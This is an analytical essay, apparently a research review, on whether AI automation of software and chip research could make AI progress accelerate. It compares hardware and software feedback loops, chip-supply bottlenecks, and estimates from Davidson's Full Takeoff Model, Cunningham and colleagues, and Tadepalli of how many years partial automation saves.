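*GATE* also assumes that 30% of the stock wears out or becomes obsolete each year, so the second row shows the cost of keeping the stock constant. *GATE* bases that rate on how often graphics chips failed in Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019.

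The default costs look too high for recent years. When computing power grows 2.6-fold a year, additions run at about 96% of the stock per year as a continuous rate, which is close to the bottom row. The defaults imply that new computing power then costs about nine times as much as under slow expansion, but it became cheaper every year from 2023 to 2025. Nvidia's large profit margin doesn't explain the difference, because *GATE*'s starting price of $30,000 for an H100 already includes it. The lowest settings, which give a multiple of about 2.3, fit better. But AI chip production may have been unusually easy to expand in these years, because it started from a small share of the semiconductor industry.

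### Growth since 2023

AI computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI. That growth comes from both better chips and more of them, so it can't be compared directly with Davidson's 22%.

Epoch AI's sales estimates separate growth in the number of chips from improvement in the average chip. Nvidia sold 5.8 times as much computing power in the last quarter of 2023 as in the last quarter of 2022. It sold 2.7 times as many chips, and the average chip was 2.2 times as powerful. Broadcom, which produces TPUs for Google, shipped twice as much computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second. Epoch AI estimates that the number of chips rose by about 65%, so the average chip became 1.2 times as powerful. In both cases, the larger number of chips contributed more to the growth than the improvement in the average chip.

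Industry-wide, the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI finds some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant. Performance per chip has grown about 1.6-fold a year since 2015. If the average chip sold has improved at the same rate, the number of AI chips sold has grown by about 56% a year, slightly above the top of Davidson's range.

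Davidson's assumption is about the world's total chip production, so this doesn't show that it is wrong. Production of AI chips can grow faster for a time by taking factory capacity from phones and computers. In 2025, the four largest American designers of AI chips used only about 12% of the world's supply of advanced logic, the silicon that does the calculations, according to Epoch AI. If each chip keeps needing the same amount of silicon, growth of 56% a year would use up the whole supply in about five years with no new factories, or in about ten years if supply grew by 25% a year. After that, production of AI chips could grow only as fast as factory capacity.

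A single developer can increase its computing power even faster by getting a larger share of the chips. In 2025, OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold, while Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled. The Full Takeoff Model includes this effect. Davidson guesses that the share of the world's computing power used for the largest training run could grow by a factor of 10 to 1,000 before reaching a practical limit. Until then, slow factories do little to limit the largest training run.

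### The bottlenecks of 2026

A chip needs logic, memory and packaging, so the scarcest of the three determines how many chips the industry can make. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), the bottleneck has moved since late 2024 and early 2025, when it was advanced packaging, which joins the logic to the memory. TSMC expanded its packaging capacity during 2025, and the shortage eased within about a year.

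High-bandwidth memory then became the bottleneck. The four designers used nearly all the world's supply in the second half of 2025, so they could no longer get more by outbidding other buyers. The three companies that make this memory have sold almost everything they can produce, and the shortage will probably last through 2027. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines and lithography machines at SK Hynix, one of the three. Advanced logic may be the next bottleneck, because Nvidia's new Rubin chips use a more advanced manufacturing process and AI will take a larger share of the capacity.

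During the memory shortage, the value of a new chip design depends on how much memory it needs. A chip that does twice as much arithmetic with the same amount of memory can double total computing power. If it also needs twice as much memory, the industry can make only half as many chips, and total computing power stays the same. AI that improves only the arithmetic circuits may add no computing power until memory makers expand production.

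Data centres also need electricity. By late 2025, AI data centres had a capacity of tens of gigawatts, and Epoch AI warns that chips will sit in warehouses if the grid can't supply enough power or power companies can't build new plants fast enough. Leading chips do about 40% more computation per watt each year. If the average efficiency of all chips in use rose at that pace, a 2.6-fold increase in computing power in a year would still require 1.9 times as much electricity.

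Better chips help more with the electricity limit than with the others. Nvidia's B200 does about three times as much computation per watt as its A100 from 2020. A data centre that can't get a larger grid connection can therefore triple its computing power by replacing A100s with B200s, if it can buy enough of them. Scarce electricity gives owners a reason to replace old chips sooner, so the installed stock improves faster.

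### Could AI speed up construction?

AI could shorten some of the work of building a fab, such as drawing up plans, preparing permit applications and scheduling contractors. But people still have to pour the concrete and install the machines, and a single lithography machine can weigh 165 tons. Amdahl's law applies here too. If a fab takes two years to build and AI eliminates the work that fills a quarter of that time, the fab opens six months earlier, or three months earlier if AI only doubles the speed of that work. Permit offices and equipment suppliers may also work no faster than before, even if the builder finishes its own paperwork sooner.

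AI may increase the output of existing fabs sooner. For example, if half the pieces of silicon a fab makes work and AI helps engineers raise that to three quarters, the fab produces 50% more working silicon without any construction. Engineers would still have to test the changes on real production lines, and this kind of gain ends once every piece works. While memory is the bottleneck, memory makers would also have to make such improvements in their factories to increase the number of AI chips.

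*GATE* leaves out both possibilities. Its research equations let hardware become more cost-effective, but the two-year adjustment timescale stays the same however capable AI becomes.

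## Is the software loop or the hardware loop stronger before full automation?

Hardware research has had much higher returns than software research, but better chips take years to arrive, while a better algorithm can run on every installed chip immediately. Which loop is stronger therefore depends on how long the two loops have to run before full automation.

### A quarter of the tasks

To compare the loops on one scale, we can multiply the growth in research input that comes from AI by the returns to research, *r*. This gives the eventual gain in the technology's growth rate, in percentage points a year. The table uses figures from the *Takeoff speeds report* for AI that does a quarter of the cognitive tasks in each field, with AI labour growing by 100% a year. (These are continuous rates, so 100% means 2.7-fold a year.)

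| | Software | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of cognitive work in research | 100% | 70% |
| Growth in research input due to AI | 25 points | 17.5 points |
| Returns to research (r) | 1.25 | 5.2 |
| Eventual gain in growth | 31 points | 91 points |

AI adds less to hardware research than to software research because equipment accounts for 30% of the work in hardware. Hardware's higher returns more than make up for this, so its eventual gain is almost three times as large as software's. If *r* for software is 2.5, Davidson's estimate before halving it, the software gain doubles to about 62 points, which is still only two thirds of the hardware gain.

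Both gains build up slowly because progress depends on cumulative research, and the hardware gain takes longer. The next table gives estimates of how many times better each technology becomes than it would have been without AI. They assume that research input had long grown by 20% a year in software and 5% in hardware, and that AI then raises those rates by the 25 and 17.5 percentage points while everything else continues as before. The last column includes a two-year delay for making and installing new chips.

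| Years after AI starts to help | Software, r = 1.25 | Software, r = 2.5 | Hardware, no production delay | Hardware, two-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 4.1 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 8.4 | 71 | 18 | 6.2 |
| 15 | 40 | 1,600 | 610 | 130 |

With the two-year delay, software leads for the first 11 years if its *r* is 1.25, and for about 26 years if its *r* is 2.5. Even if factories could make new chips instantly, hardware would take five to six years to overtake software with an *r* of 1.25. The figures for 15 years are probably too high for both technologies, because the calculation doesn't account for progress slowing near physical limits.

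The hardware loop may never become stronger than the software loop if AI does much less of the work in hardware research. With *r* at 1.25 for software, the hardware loop eventually becomes stronger only if AI's share of the cognitive tasks in hardware research is at least about a third of its share in software research. With *r* at 2.5, it must be more than two thirds. AI already writes most of the code at some AI companies but has few documented results in chip manufacturing. If AI did half the tasks in software research and a tenth of those in hardware research, the eventual gains would be 62 points for software and 36 for hardware, even with *r* at 1.25.

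The comparison also depends on whose research counts as hardware research. The *r* of 5.2 is based on research spending across the whole semiconductor industry, which grew by 5.4% a year. Nvidia's own research spending grew by 14% a year from 2005 to 2021, according to the *Takeoff speeds report*. Using Nvidia's growth rate lowers *r* to 2 and the eventual hardware gain from 91 points to 35, barely more than software's 31. An estimate of 35 points is probably too low, because Nvidia's chips also improved through research by suppliers such as TSMC, whose research spending grew by only 4–5% a year. But 91 points is clearly not a safe estimate either. A narrower definition of hardware research would also shorten the delay, because cumulative spending is only about seven times annual spending at 14% growth, compared with 20 times at 5% growth.

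### How two weak loops can accelerate together

The software and hardware loops also strengthen each other. The amount of AI labour that a fixed budget can buy depends on both software efficiency and FLOP per dollar, and that labour can work on either technology.

Suppose software becomes 1% more efficient, so the same budget supplies 1% more AI labour. If AI does a quarter of the cognitive tasks in both fields, the extra labour eventually makes software another 0.31% better and chips 0.91% better. Together these improvements supply about 1.22% more AI labour, and the next round adds about 1.5%. Each gain is larger than the last, so progress accelerates even if human research and spending don't grow.

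Neither loop could do this alone. If only software responded to the extra labour, the first 1% would lead to 0.31%, then 0.10%, and soon almost nothing. If only hardware responded, the gains would shrink more slowly, to 0.91%, then 0.83%, and so on. Davidson mentions in a footnote to the *Takeoff speeds report* that a joint hardware-and-software singularity could happen even if neither field met the condition by itself.

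The example is optimistic because it uses the Cobb-Douglas formula. If AI labour had a weight of 5%, as in the earlier example with σ = 0.61, each round would be about a quarter as large as the one before, even with both loops running. The hardware part of every round also has to wait for new chips, so an acceleration that depends on it would start slowly.

### A network of research sectors

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends this reasoning to a network of research sectors. In the model, research and automation in one sector make research in other sectors more productive, and higher economic output funds more research. Growth accelerates if these two kinds of feedback together outweigh the tendency of ideas to get harder to find.

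Cunningham and colleagues describe how to calculate the strength of these loops. They start with a matrix, a table of numbers showing how much a 1% increase in each accumulating input, such as algorithmic efficiency or training compute, speeds up the growth of each of the others. The matrix's dominant eigenvalue is a single number that summarises the strength of all the loops, including indirect ones that pass through several sectors. Progress accelerates if it is above 1.

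In the example with software and chips, the corresponding number is 1.22, the ratio of each round to the previous one. We can get it by adding 0.31 and 0.91 because better software and better chips both increase the same supply of AI labour. We need the full matrix when technologies help each other unequally, for example if better chips helped chip design more than they helped software research.

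The network model's main simulation, which uses recent trends in AI progress, fully automates software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors. It reaches a singularity, which in the model means infinite growth, within six years.

Even 5% automation outside software could determine whether an acceleration lasts. With Davidson's 2023 values, AI that does 5% of the cognitive tasks in hardware research adds 0.18 to the combined strength of the loops. If *r* for software were 0.9, fully automating software research would not be enough for a lasting acceleration, but the extra 0.18 would raise the total to 1.08, which would be enough. These numbers are illustrative, not the simulation's own values.

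The simulation is most relevant to the period after AI can do all software research but before it can do all cognitive work. It provides little evidence about the earlier period, when people still do much of the software research. The model also allows for bottlenecks, and Davidson and colleagues find that these don't overturn the result if AI takes over new tasks fast enough.

### Chip technology and chip production

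*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) splits the hardware loop into chip technology and chip production. Chip technology covers all the cognitive research and design work at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. Chip production means making more chips and building more factories, which takes physical work, so this loop needs robots as well as AI.

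The table gives estimates of how likely each loop is to make progress accelerate once AI has fully automated the work in it. These estimates leave out human obstacles such as regulation.

| Loops running | Returns (r) | Chance of acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Software | around 1, possibly slightly higher | 50% |
| Chip technology | comfortably above 1 | 65% |
| Chip production | robustly above 1 | 80% |
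| Software and chip technology | sum of the two | 75% |
| All three | sum of all three | 90% |

For chip technology, they multiply the earlier *r* of about 5 by 60%, their assumed share of cognitive labour in hardware research, which gives 3. They then double it to 6, because cheaper computation lets developers train more capable AI as well as run more of it. Finally, they reduce it to about 4 because returns will have fallen by then, and somewhat further because experts think current chip technology is approaching fundamental limits.

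In chip production, *r* is about 1 even if the robots never improve, because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories. It is higher if the robots also help develop better robots. Scarce raw materials could push *r* below 1, but in the past innovation has more than made up for such shortages.

The combined chances are lower than they would be if the loops were independent. With independent loops, the chance that either software or chip technology could accelerate progress on its own would already be 82.5%, not counting cases where they succeed only together. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill expect the same problems to weaken several loops at once. For example, more intelligence may not help research much if progress mostly depends on something else. They call their work a rough research note, and the percentages are judgements rather than the output of a model.

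Before full automation, people still build the factories, so the production loop hardly operates. But AI can increase the number of chips by earning money to pay for them.

### Revenue and investment

In the Full Takeoff Model, AI that does a share *f* of the economy's cognitive tasks adds half of *f* times the growth rate of AI labour to economic growth. The factor is one half because the *Takeoff speeds report* gives physical capital the other 50% of the weight in production. If AI does a quarter of the tasks and AI labour grows by 100% a year, the economy and spending on chips both grow 12.5 percentage points faster. At a given price, twice as much money buys twice as many chips (returns of 1), so this loop also adds 12.5 points to the growth of effective compute, less than half of what the software loop eventually adds.

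Davidson expects chip spending to grow 22% a year anyway. By the same calculation, AI adds more than that only once it does about 45% of the economy's tasks, compared with about 25% for research. Davidson considers the 45% figure conservative, because companies would probably use AI disproportionately to make more chips.

Actual effects on the economy are still far below 12.5 points. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives. Nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

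Within AI companies the loop is much faster, with revenue growing about threefold a year. But outside investors fund most of their spending, based on what they expect AI to earn. This funding can speed up the loop by paying for chips years before the revenue arrives, but the loop can break if investors lose confidence while the models are still improving. Cunningham and colleagues want to know how a company's cost of raising money changes when its AI improves, but nobody has a credible estimate.

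Money helps AI improve in two ways. It can buy compute and data for training, which makes the next model more capable even if algorithms don't improve. It can also buy compute for experiments and automated researchers, which leads to better algorithms. In principle, the first way alone could be enough for a self-sustaining acceleration.

Higher chip prices would weaken both effects. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* warns that greater demand for computing hardware could drive prices up, although it considers it very likely that better technology will reduce them substantially. If a developer doubles its spending while chips become 25% more expensive, it gets only 1.6 times as much computing power. Better chip designs and more factories would therefore strengthen the revenue loop too.

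### Can a forecast leave hardware out?

Some recent models leave out the hardware loop. Cunningham and colleagues hold computing power fixed in their main model. In their extended version, higher output pays for more compute, but AI doesn't help design the chips. When they fit the model to data, they leave out the economic loops too, partly for simplicity and partly because they expect those loops to be slower. Davidson and Houlden also hold computing power fixed, because they study how far software alone could go.

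There is a good case that this leaves out too much. Measured returns to research have been higher for hardware than for software, and better chips supply compute for training, experiments and automated researchers. They would help most where a software loop on fixed hardware is weakest, for instance if researchers can find the important improvements only by running large experiments. Chips would also matter more if software has little room left to improve, as *GATE* assumes by default.

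The main reply is that software improvements reach every installed chip at once, whereas the need to manufacture new chips would slow even a very strong hardware loop, as the *Takeoff speeds report* notes. In the table of gains over time, five years of help from AI makes hardware only 1.3 times better after the two-year delay, while software becomes two to four times better.

If full automation of all cognitive work is less than about five years away, a forecast that leaves out AI's help with chip research probably loses little accuracy. If it is 10 or 15 years away, the hardware loop could contribute as much as the software loop or more, and a model that omits it may predict full automation too late and underestimate how many years partial automation saves. Even a short-term forecast needs to include growth in the number of chips, which is separate from chip research and already adds a lot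 to computing power each year.

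## Can progress keep accelerating while people still do part of the research?

Partial automation can speed up progress once, accelerate it for a while, or keep accelerating it. If AI takes over some research tasks and then gets no better at research, the one-time speedup fades unless the company adds staff or chips. A temporary acceleration ends when the parts of the system that AI can improve reach their limits or no longer matter much to overall efficiency.

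In a self-sustaining acceleration, each improvement in AI adds enough research effort to find the next, harder improvement in less time than the last one took. Cunningham and colleagues define it as AI accelerating its own progress "without any growth in exogenous inputs", such as human labour and training compute. Only this kind of acceleration can continue with a fixed staff and stock of chips, and that staff may still do part of the research. The doubled pace that METR measured at Anthropic does not show that such an acceleration has begun, because the company's staff and computing power were growing too.

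Accelerating progress does not have to become infinite at a finite date, although it does in some models. Ord describes growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite. Infinite growth would require the time for each cycle of the feedback loop to shrink rapidly towards zero, but Chan and colleagues note that a single training run can now take three months or more.

### The strength of the loop

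Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. In the September 2026 version of their paper, Cunningham and colleagues show that this loop sustains an acceleration if

returns to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

Each response is an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. The product of these elasticities measures the strength of the loop. If the product is below 1, the gains die out.

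Cunningham and colleagues use an *r* of 1 for the returns to research. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which models trained with ten times as much computation score about 15 points higher. If better algorithms help as much as more computation does, gaining one point requires algorithms that are about 17% more efficient. With *r* at 1, each 17% improvement takes 17% more research than the one before, so research effort has to rise by 17% with every point to keep progress steady. They give this threshold as 15%, which is the same growth expressed as a continuous rate. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make the company's research about 15% more productive to meet the threshold.

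Their estimate of the actual gain is lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain in a survey. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, which makes the strength of the loop a little under 0.6.

A loop of that strength can still bring full automation closer, even though it cannot sustain an acceleration by itself. If staff and chips keep growing, the loop eventually makes software efficiency grow more than twice as fast as it would with the same staff and chips but no help from AI.

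### How reliable is the 9%?

The weakest input is the response of research effort to AI capability, for which Cunningham and colleagues say they have almost no evidence. In a July 2026 note for METR, two of them call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The 9% is an average over a period in which the response was probably rising. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the response rose linearly from zero, it reached about 18% by the end of the period, which is above the threshold.

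However, they think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It also covers only labour, while research effort includes experiments too. If labour has a weight of 0.55, as in Greenblatt's formula, four times as much labour gives only 2.1 times as much research effort. The average response is then 5% per point, and even the straight-line version ends at about 10%. The calculation also combines results for two models, since the survey was about Claude Mythos Preview and the 16 points are for Opus 4.8.

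Cunningham and colleagues also describe a way to estimate the response from spending:

response = γ × share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers

γ measures how much a more capable model is worth compared with more copies of the old one. Older estimates range from 0.15 to 0.3. At 0.3, a gain of one point is worth about 35% more copies. Even at 0.3, companies would have to spend half of their research budgets on running AI researchers to reach the 15% threshold. If the true share is about a tenth, the response is only 1.5–3%, far below the 9% from the survey. The estimates of γ come from a 2023 report that compares different tasks and generations of models, so this method is also inconclusive.

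The threshold depends on *r*. If algorithms improve tenfold a year and research input triples, *r* is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, which the survey figure already exceeds. If algorithms improve only 2.5-fold a year, *r* is about 0.8 and the threshold rises to about 18%. The response of capability to algorithms is the best-measured of the three inputs, but the estimate comes from comparing models trained with different amounts of computation. Better algorithms may raise capability by less than this estimate implies when computing power is fixed, since many past improvements mainly helped large training runs.

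### Why AI has to improve in two ways

Tadepalli's model separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work AI does per chip on those tasks. Doing the same task better also counts as efficiency.

In this model, from October 2026, human staff and chips stay fixed, and the tasks are complements. The table uses the model's formula, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.61, to show how many times faster the staff get research done with AI than without it.

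| Share of tasks people still do | AI labour 100 times human labour | AI labour 10,000 times human labour | Unlimited AI labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.5 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| 25% | 23 | 34 | 35 |
| 12.5% | 57 | 187 | 207 |
| 6.25% | 86 | 880 | 1,220 |

In the top row, increasing AI labour a hundredfold adds almost nothing to the speed-up. In the column where AI labour is 100 times human labour, automating more tasks helps less and less, because the same chips are spread over more of the work. The speed-up in that column can never exceed 101, which is the total of human and AI labour when human labour counts as 1.

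So progress keeps accelerating only if both of these are above 1:

efficiency returns = growth of efficiency / growth of research input

capability returns = rate at which the human share shrinks / ((1 − σ) × growth of research input)

The growth rates come from past data, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. Efficiency returns are the *r* from earlier sections, applied to the computation needed to run AI. Capability returns are how many times the ceiling in the last column doubles each time cumulative research doubles. The smaller of these two returns determines whether progress speeds up in the long run.

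In this model, AI never automates all research, because each advance removes only a proportion of the work that people still do. Their share may fall from 50% to 25% and then to 12.5%, but it never reaches zero. Progress can still keep accelerating, because the maximum speed of research rises about sixfold each time the human share halves, without limit. Whether it does depends on how fast AI takes over the remaining tasks. If automation stopped at 94%, research could never go more than about 1,200 times as fast, and the acceleration would eventually end.

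*Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth* argues that partial automation can cause a temporary period of explosive economic growth, although the slowest-improving task determines growth in the long run.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues find a much lower requirement when they model the whole economy, where higher output also pays for more chips and research. They calculate in World Commerce Review that growth becomes explosive once AI does 13% of the tasks in every sector, and that 8% is enough to double long-run growth. But these figures use the Cobb-Douglas formula, which leaves out bottlenecks, and explosive growth could take many decades to develop if automation is only just above the 13% threshold.

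### Tadepalli's estimates

To measure efficiency growth, Tadepalli averages four estimates of how fast the computation needed for a fixed level of performance has fallen. Tadepalli gives half the weight to the only estimate that covers the computation used to run models, a 3.2-fold gain per year on a test of graduate-level science questions. The weighted average is a 2.5-fold gain per year. Staff at leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year. Dividing the continuous growth rate of efficiency by that of staff gives efficiency returns of 1.07, with a 95% range from 0.45 to 2.52.

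Capability is harder to measure because there is no public list of research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that AI completes in half of its attempts. The time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software and the rest to larger training runs. The lengths of METR's test tasks suggest that each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining work. At these rates, software progress alone cuts the human share of the work by more than two thirds a year. The resulting estimate of capability returns is 3.45, with a 95% range from 0.60 to 8.22.

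Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from their plausible ranges.

| Returns above 1 | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both (progress keeps accelerating) | 49% |
| Capability only | 37% |
| Efficiency only | 7% |
| Neither | 7% |

Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of a self-sustaining acceleration, because it depends on input ranges chosen using noisy historical data. The finding that efficiency is the more likely obstacle is more robust, since efficiency returns are the lower of the two in 80% of the simulations. None of the simulations in the fifth with the slowest efficiency gains accelerate, compared with 85% in the fifth with the fastest.

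Reasonable changes to the inputs move efficiency returns above or below 1. Using only the estimate for running costs raises them to 1.36. Counting experiment compute as part of research input makes the total input grow faster, which lowers returns to 0.8.

The estimate of capability returns has a larger margin for error, but it depends on very few long tasks. Tadepalli estimated how work divides between shorter and longer tasks from only 15 tasks that take people more than four hours, and none took more than 18.5 hours. Research projects can last months. At the low end of Tadepalli's range, each doubling of the time horizon automates only 30% of the remaining work, and capability returns fall to about 1.4. They fall below 1 if we also assume that extra work on one task cannot make up for any of the shortage on another.

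### Do the two results conflict?

Cunningham and colleagues find that the loop is too weak to keep progress accelerating, while progress does accelerate in about half of Tadepalli's simulations. The results differ mainly because Cunningham and colleagues estimate the loop's strength from about a year and a half of recent progress, when people still did much of the research, whereas Tadepalli calculates the strength it approaches as the human share of the research shrinks towards zero.

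The two numbers are comparable. The loop's strength is a little under 0.6 in the first calculation and approaches 1.07, the lower of the two returns, in the second. As AI takes over more tasks, research effort responds more strongly to better AI, so the loop can be too weak to keep progress accelerating now but become strong enough later. Chan and colleagues similarly judge that productivity gains are still below the threshold but that newer systems are likely approaching it. They cite Cunningham and colleagues for this, so their judgment is not independent evidence.

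Both calculations also estimate returns to research close to 1, and both rely partly on the same data on pre-training efficiency and staff numbers. If those data are misleading, both results could be wrong in the same direction. A shortage of experiments could stop the loop from getting stronger. Tadepalli's model leaves out experiments, and Cunningham and colleagues' calibration doesn't predict how the loop's strength will change if experiments become the bottleneck.

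### Gains in narrow skills

The loop needs only the skills that improve algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues call these narrow capabilities and distinguish them from the broad capabilities that determine what AI can do in the rest of the economy. AI could improve faster and faster at coding, mathematics and tuning training runs, where a computer can quickly check the results, while still improving slowly at other work. Full automation of coding might then come early without bringing full automation of all cognitive work much closer.

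Data is one possible reason why broad AI capabilities might not keep pace with algorithms. An agent can change an algorithm, measure the result and learn from it within hours. Chan and colleagues point out that advances in fields such as biology may depend on slower, noisier or more expensive feedback from the real world. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, broad capabilities accelerate only if better algorithms keep improving them nearly as much as before. If the loop is only slightly above the threshold for acceleration, even a small decline in that effect prevents broad capabilities from accelerating.

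Tadepalli's capability estimate comes from narrow tasks. METR's test tasks have clear goals and automatic scoring. METR rates them on 16 features that make real work messy, and the average task has about three.

Even where results are easy to check, agents may run out of improvements they can find. METR measured this in the contest to train a GPT-2-level model as quickly as possible. It compared what agents and people achieve on the same budget, including the cost of experiments, to find the budget above which people achieve more. That budget was between zero and $3,000. Since people need roughly $2,500 for each 1% improvement, the agents matched them only up to a gain of about 1%. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while the newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 clearly did. Companies have released stronger models since, and the test did not include people working with agents.

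According to Cunningham and Shetty, agents could keep improving AI without people only if each doubling of the agents' time horizon made them good enough at research to more than double the horizon of the next generation. Whether this happens depends on how many fairly simple improvements are left to find.

Agents have more trouble with open-ended research. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test in which agents had six days and thousands of dollars to answer the main questions of two unpublished AI papers. The researchers who wrote those papers rejected both attempts. The agents proposed some impressive directions but soon abandoned them on the basis of poor or synthetic data. Two projects are a small sample, and other evidence suggests that AI's judgement is improving. In an Anthropic comparison that Cunningham and colleagues cite, Claude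 Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025.

Narrow progress could also lead to broad progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a system built to do well on benchmarks might discover an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples and keeps learning while people use it. Such an algorithm would help most in fields where data is scarce and feedback is slow.

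## How many years does partial automation save in economy-wide models?

Suppose that automating all cognitive work requires four orders of magnitude more effective compute than developers use now. If effective compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year, this takes 8 years. If AI doubles that pace after the first two orders of magnitude, the remaining two take 2 years instead of 4, and the total falls to 6 years. If AI doubles the pace only for the last order of magnitude, the total is 7 years.

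In economy-wide models, progress speeds up gradually as AI takes over more tasks. As a rough example, suppose AI's share of tasks rises steadily from 20% to 100% over the same four orders of magnitude, and the pace follows Amdahl's law. The time needed then falls from 8 years to 3.2. Two thirds of the saving comes from the last two orders of magnitude, when people do fewer than 40% of the tasks.

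### Seven years in the Full Takeoff Model

Davidson starts with the same 8 years as a simple estimate of the time from AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them, if only human investment drove progress. The Full Takeoff Model treats human investment in more detail and includes more bottlenecks, which lengthens the transition to about 12 years. When AI also does some of the work, the transition takes about 5 years, so automation saves about 7 years in Davidson's best-guess scenario.

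The comparison measures the effect of the work AI does, but not AI's effect on investment. Davidson describes the simple estimate as roughly the case where people use AI only for demonstrations. In that case, investors still see what AI could do and spend much more on chips and research. If they would spend less without real revenue from AI, automation saves more than seven years.

The seven years also exclude any time AI saves before it can do 20% of the economy's tasks. In the model, research tasks are slightly easier to automate than other work, so by then AI may already do, for example, 40% of AI research tasks.

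Davidson also estimates that AI's work brings full automation forward by about six years compared with the biological anchors forecast. This estimate should include the early help from partial automation, so it is odd that it is smaller than the first. But both figures are rounded and come from different comparisons.

The saving is probably smaller in most of Davidson's other simulations. *Monte Carlo analysis* reports the results of 10,000 runs with randomly drawn inputs, in which the median transition takes 2.9 years. If automation makes the transition about 2.5 times as fast in these runs too, it saves a little over four years. Davidson also tried much lower training requirements, with a median of 10^31 FLOP instead of 10^36 (using 2020 algorithms). The median transition then takes 1.7 years, and the same ratio gives a saving of about two and a half years. Both savings are rough estimates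 because the ratio comes mainly from the best-guess scenario.

### How much of the saving comes from research?

The seven-year saving combines three effects of automation: faster software research, faster hardware research, and faster economic growth, which pays for larger training runs. Davidson's summary doesn't divide the saving among them, but it does show how fast each quantity grows as full automation approaches. The table gives median doubling times in years.

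| Years before full automation | Software efficiency | FLOP per dollar | World output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 21.1 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 8.4 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Software and hardware progress speeds up only slightly between ten and five years before full automation. Most of the acceleration comes in the last two years, when little work remains to be sped up.

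We can use the table to roughly split the acceleration between output, software and hardware, because in this model faster growth in output raises spending on training by the same amount. Compared with the pace ten years before full automation, output accounts for 37% of the acceleration five years before, 27% two years before, and 15% one year before. Software and hardware account for the rest.

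This suggests that most of the saving comes from research, but the split is imprecise because part of the acceleration in software and hardware comes from hiring more people, and the medians come from different simulations. However, Davidson thinks output grows too fast in the model because it leaves out delays in deploying AI.

The model also assumes that bottlenecks limit research less than they limit the wider economy. With unlimited AI that can do every cognitive task, but no additional equipment, economic output would rise about sixfold and hardware research about a hundredfold. Davidson calls the assumed strength of these bottlenecks a wild guess.

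### Why the Bio Anchors comparison gives a different number

Davidson's median date for full automation of all cognitive work is 2043, ten years before the median in the biological anchors framework. Besides the six years from AI's own work, Davidson attributes about two years to faster growth in the share of world output spent on a training run, and about five to letting a weaker AI think for longer, which can replace part of a larger training run. These last two effects would bring the date forward even if AI did no research.

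The three effects add up to 13 years, not ten. They can overlap, and other features of the Full Takeoff Model make its forecast date later. Davidson also forecasts a harder target, AI that could do all cognitive work. He assumes this needs ten times the training compute of "transformative AI", the target of the biological anchors forecast.

Davidson also compares the two forecasts with training requirements held fixed. The gap in the table is the difference in effective compute, in orders of magnitude, between AI that can do 20% of tasks and AI that can do all of them.

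| FLOP for full automation, 2020 algorithms | Gap | Biological anchors | Full Takeoff Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^33 | 3 | 2043 | 2038 |
| 10^36 | 4 | 2050 | 2044 |
| 10^39 | 6 | 2062 | 2050 |

Davidson lists the differences as five, six and eight years, although the dates in the last row are twelve years apart. With either figure, the difference is largest where full automation is furthest away and the gap is widest, because AI then has the most time to help.

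The dates also vary between accounts of the Full Takeoff Model. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives a median date of 2045 and a transition of 3.6 years. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* (2025), the model originally predicted 2040 with Davidson's chosen settings. These differences are nearly as large as the effect of automation, so subtracting one published date from another is a poor way to measure that effect.

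### What changes the estimate most?

Davidson varied each input from a cautious to an aggressive value while holding the others fixed. The most important inputs for the length of the transition were, in order:

1. the effective compute that full automation requires
2. the gap between 20% and full automation
3. how much researchers lose by working in parallel
4. the returns to software research
5. how much easier research is to automate than other work
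6. how strongly the tasks AI can't do hold up research
7. how far longer thinking can replace training

This ranking is by the length of the transition, not by the years saved. If the requirement for full automation is fixed, a wider gap lengthens the transition but makes full automation arrive sooner.

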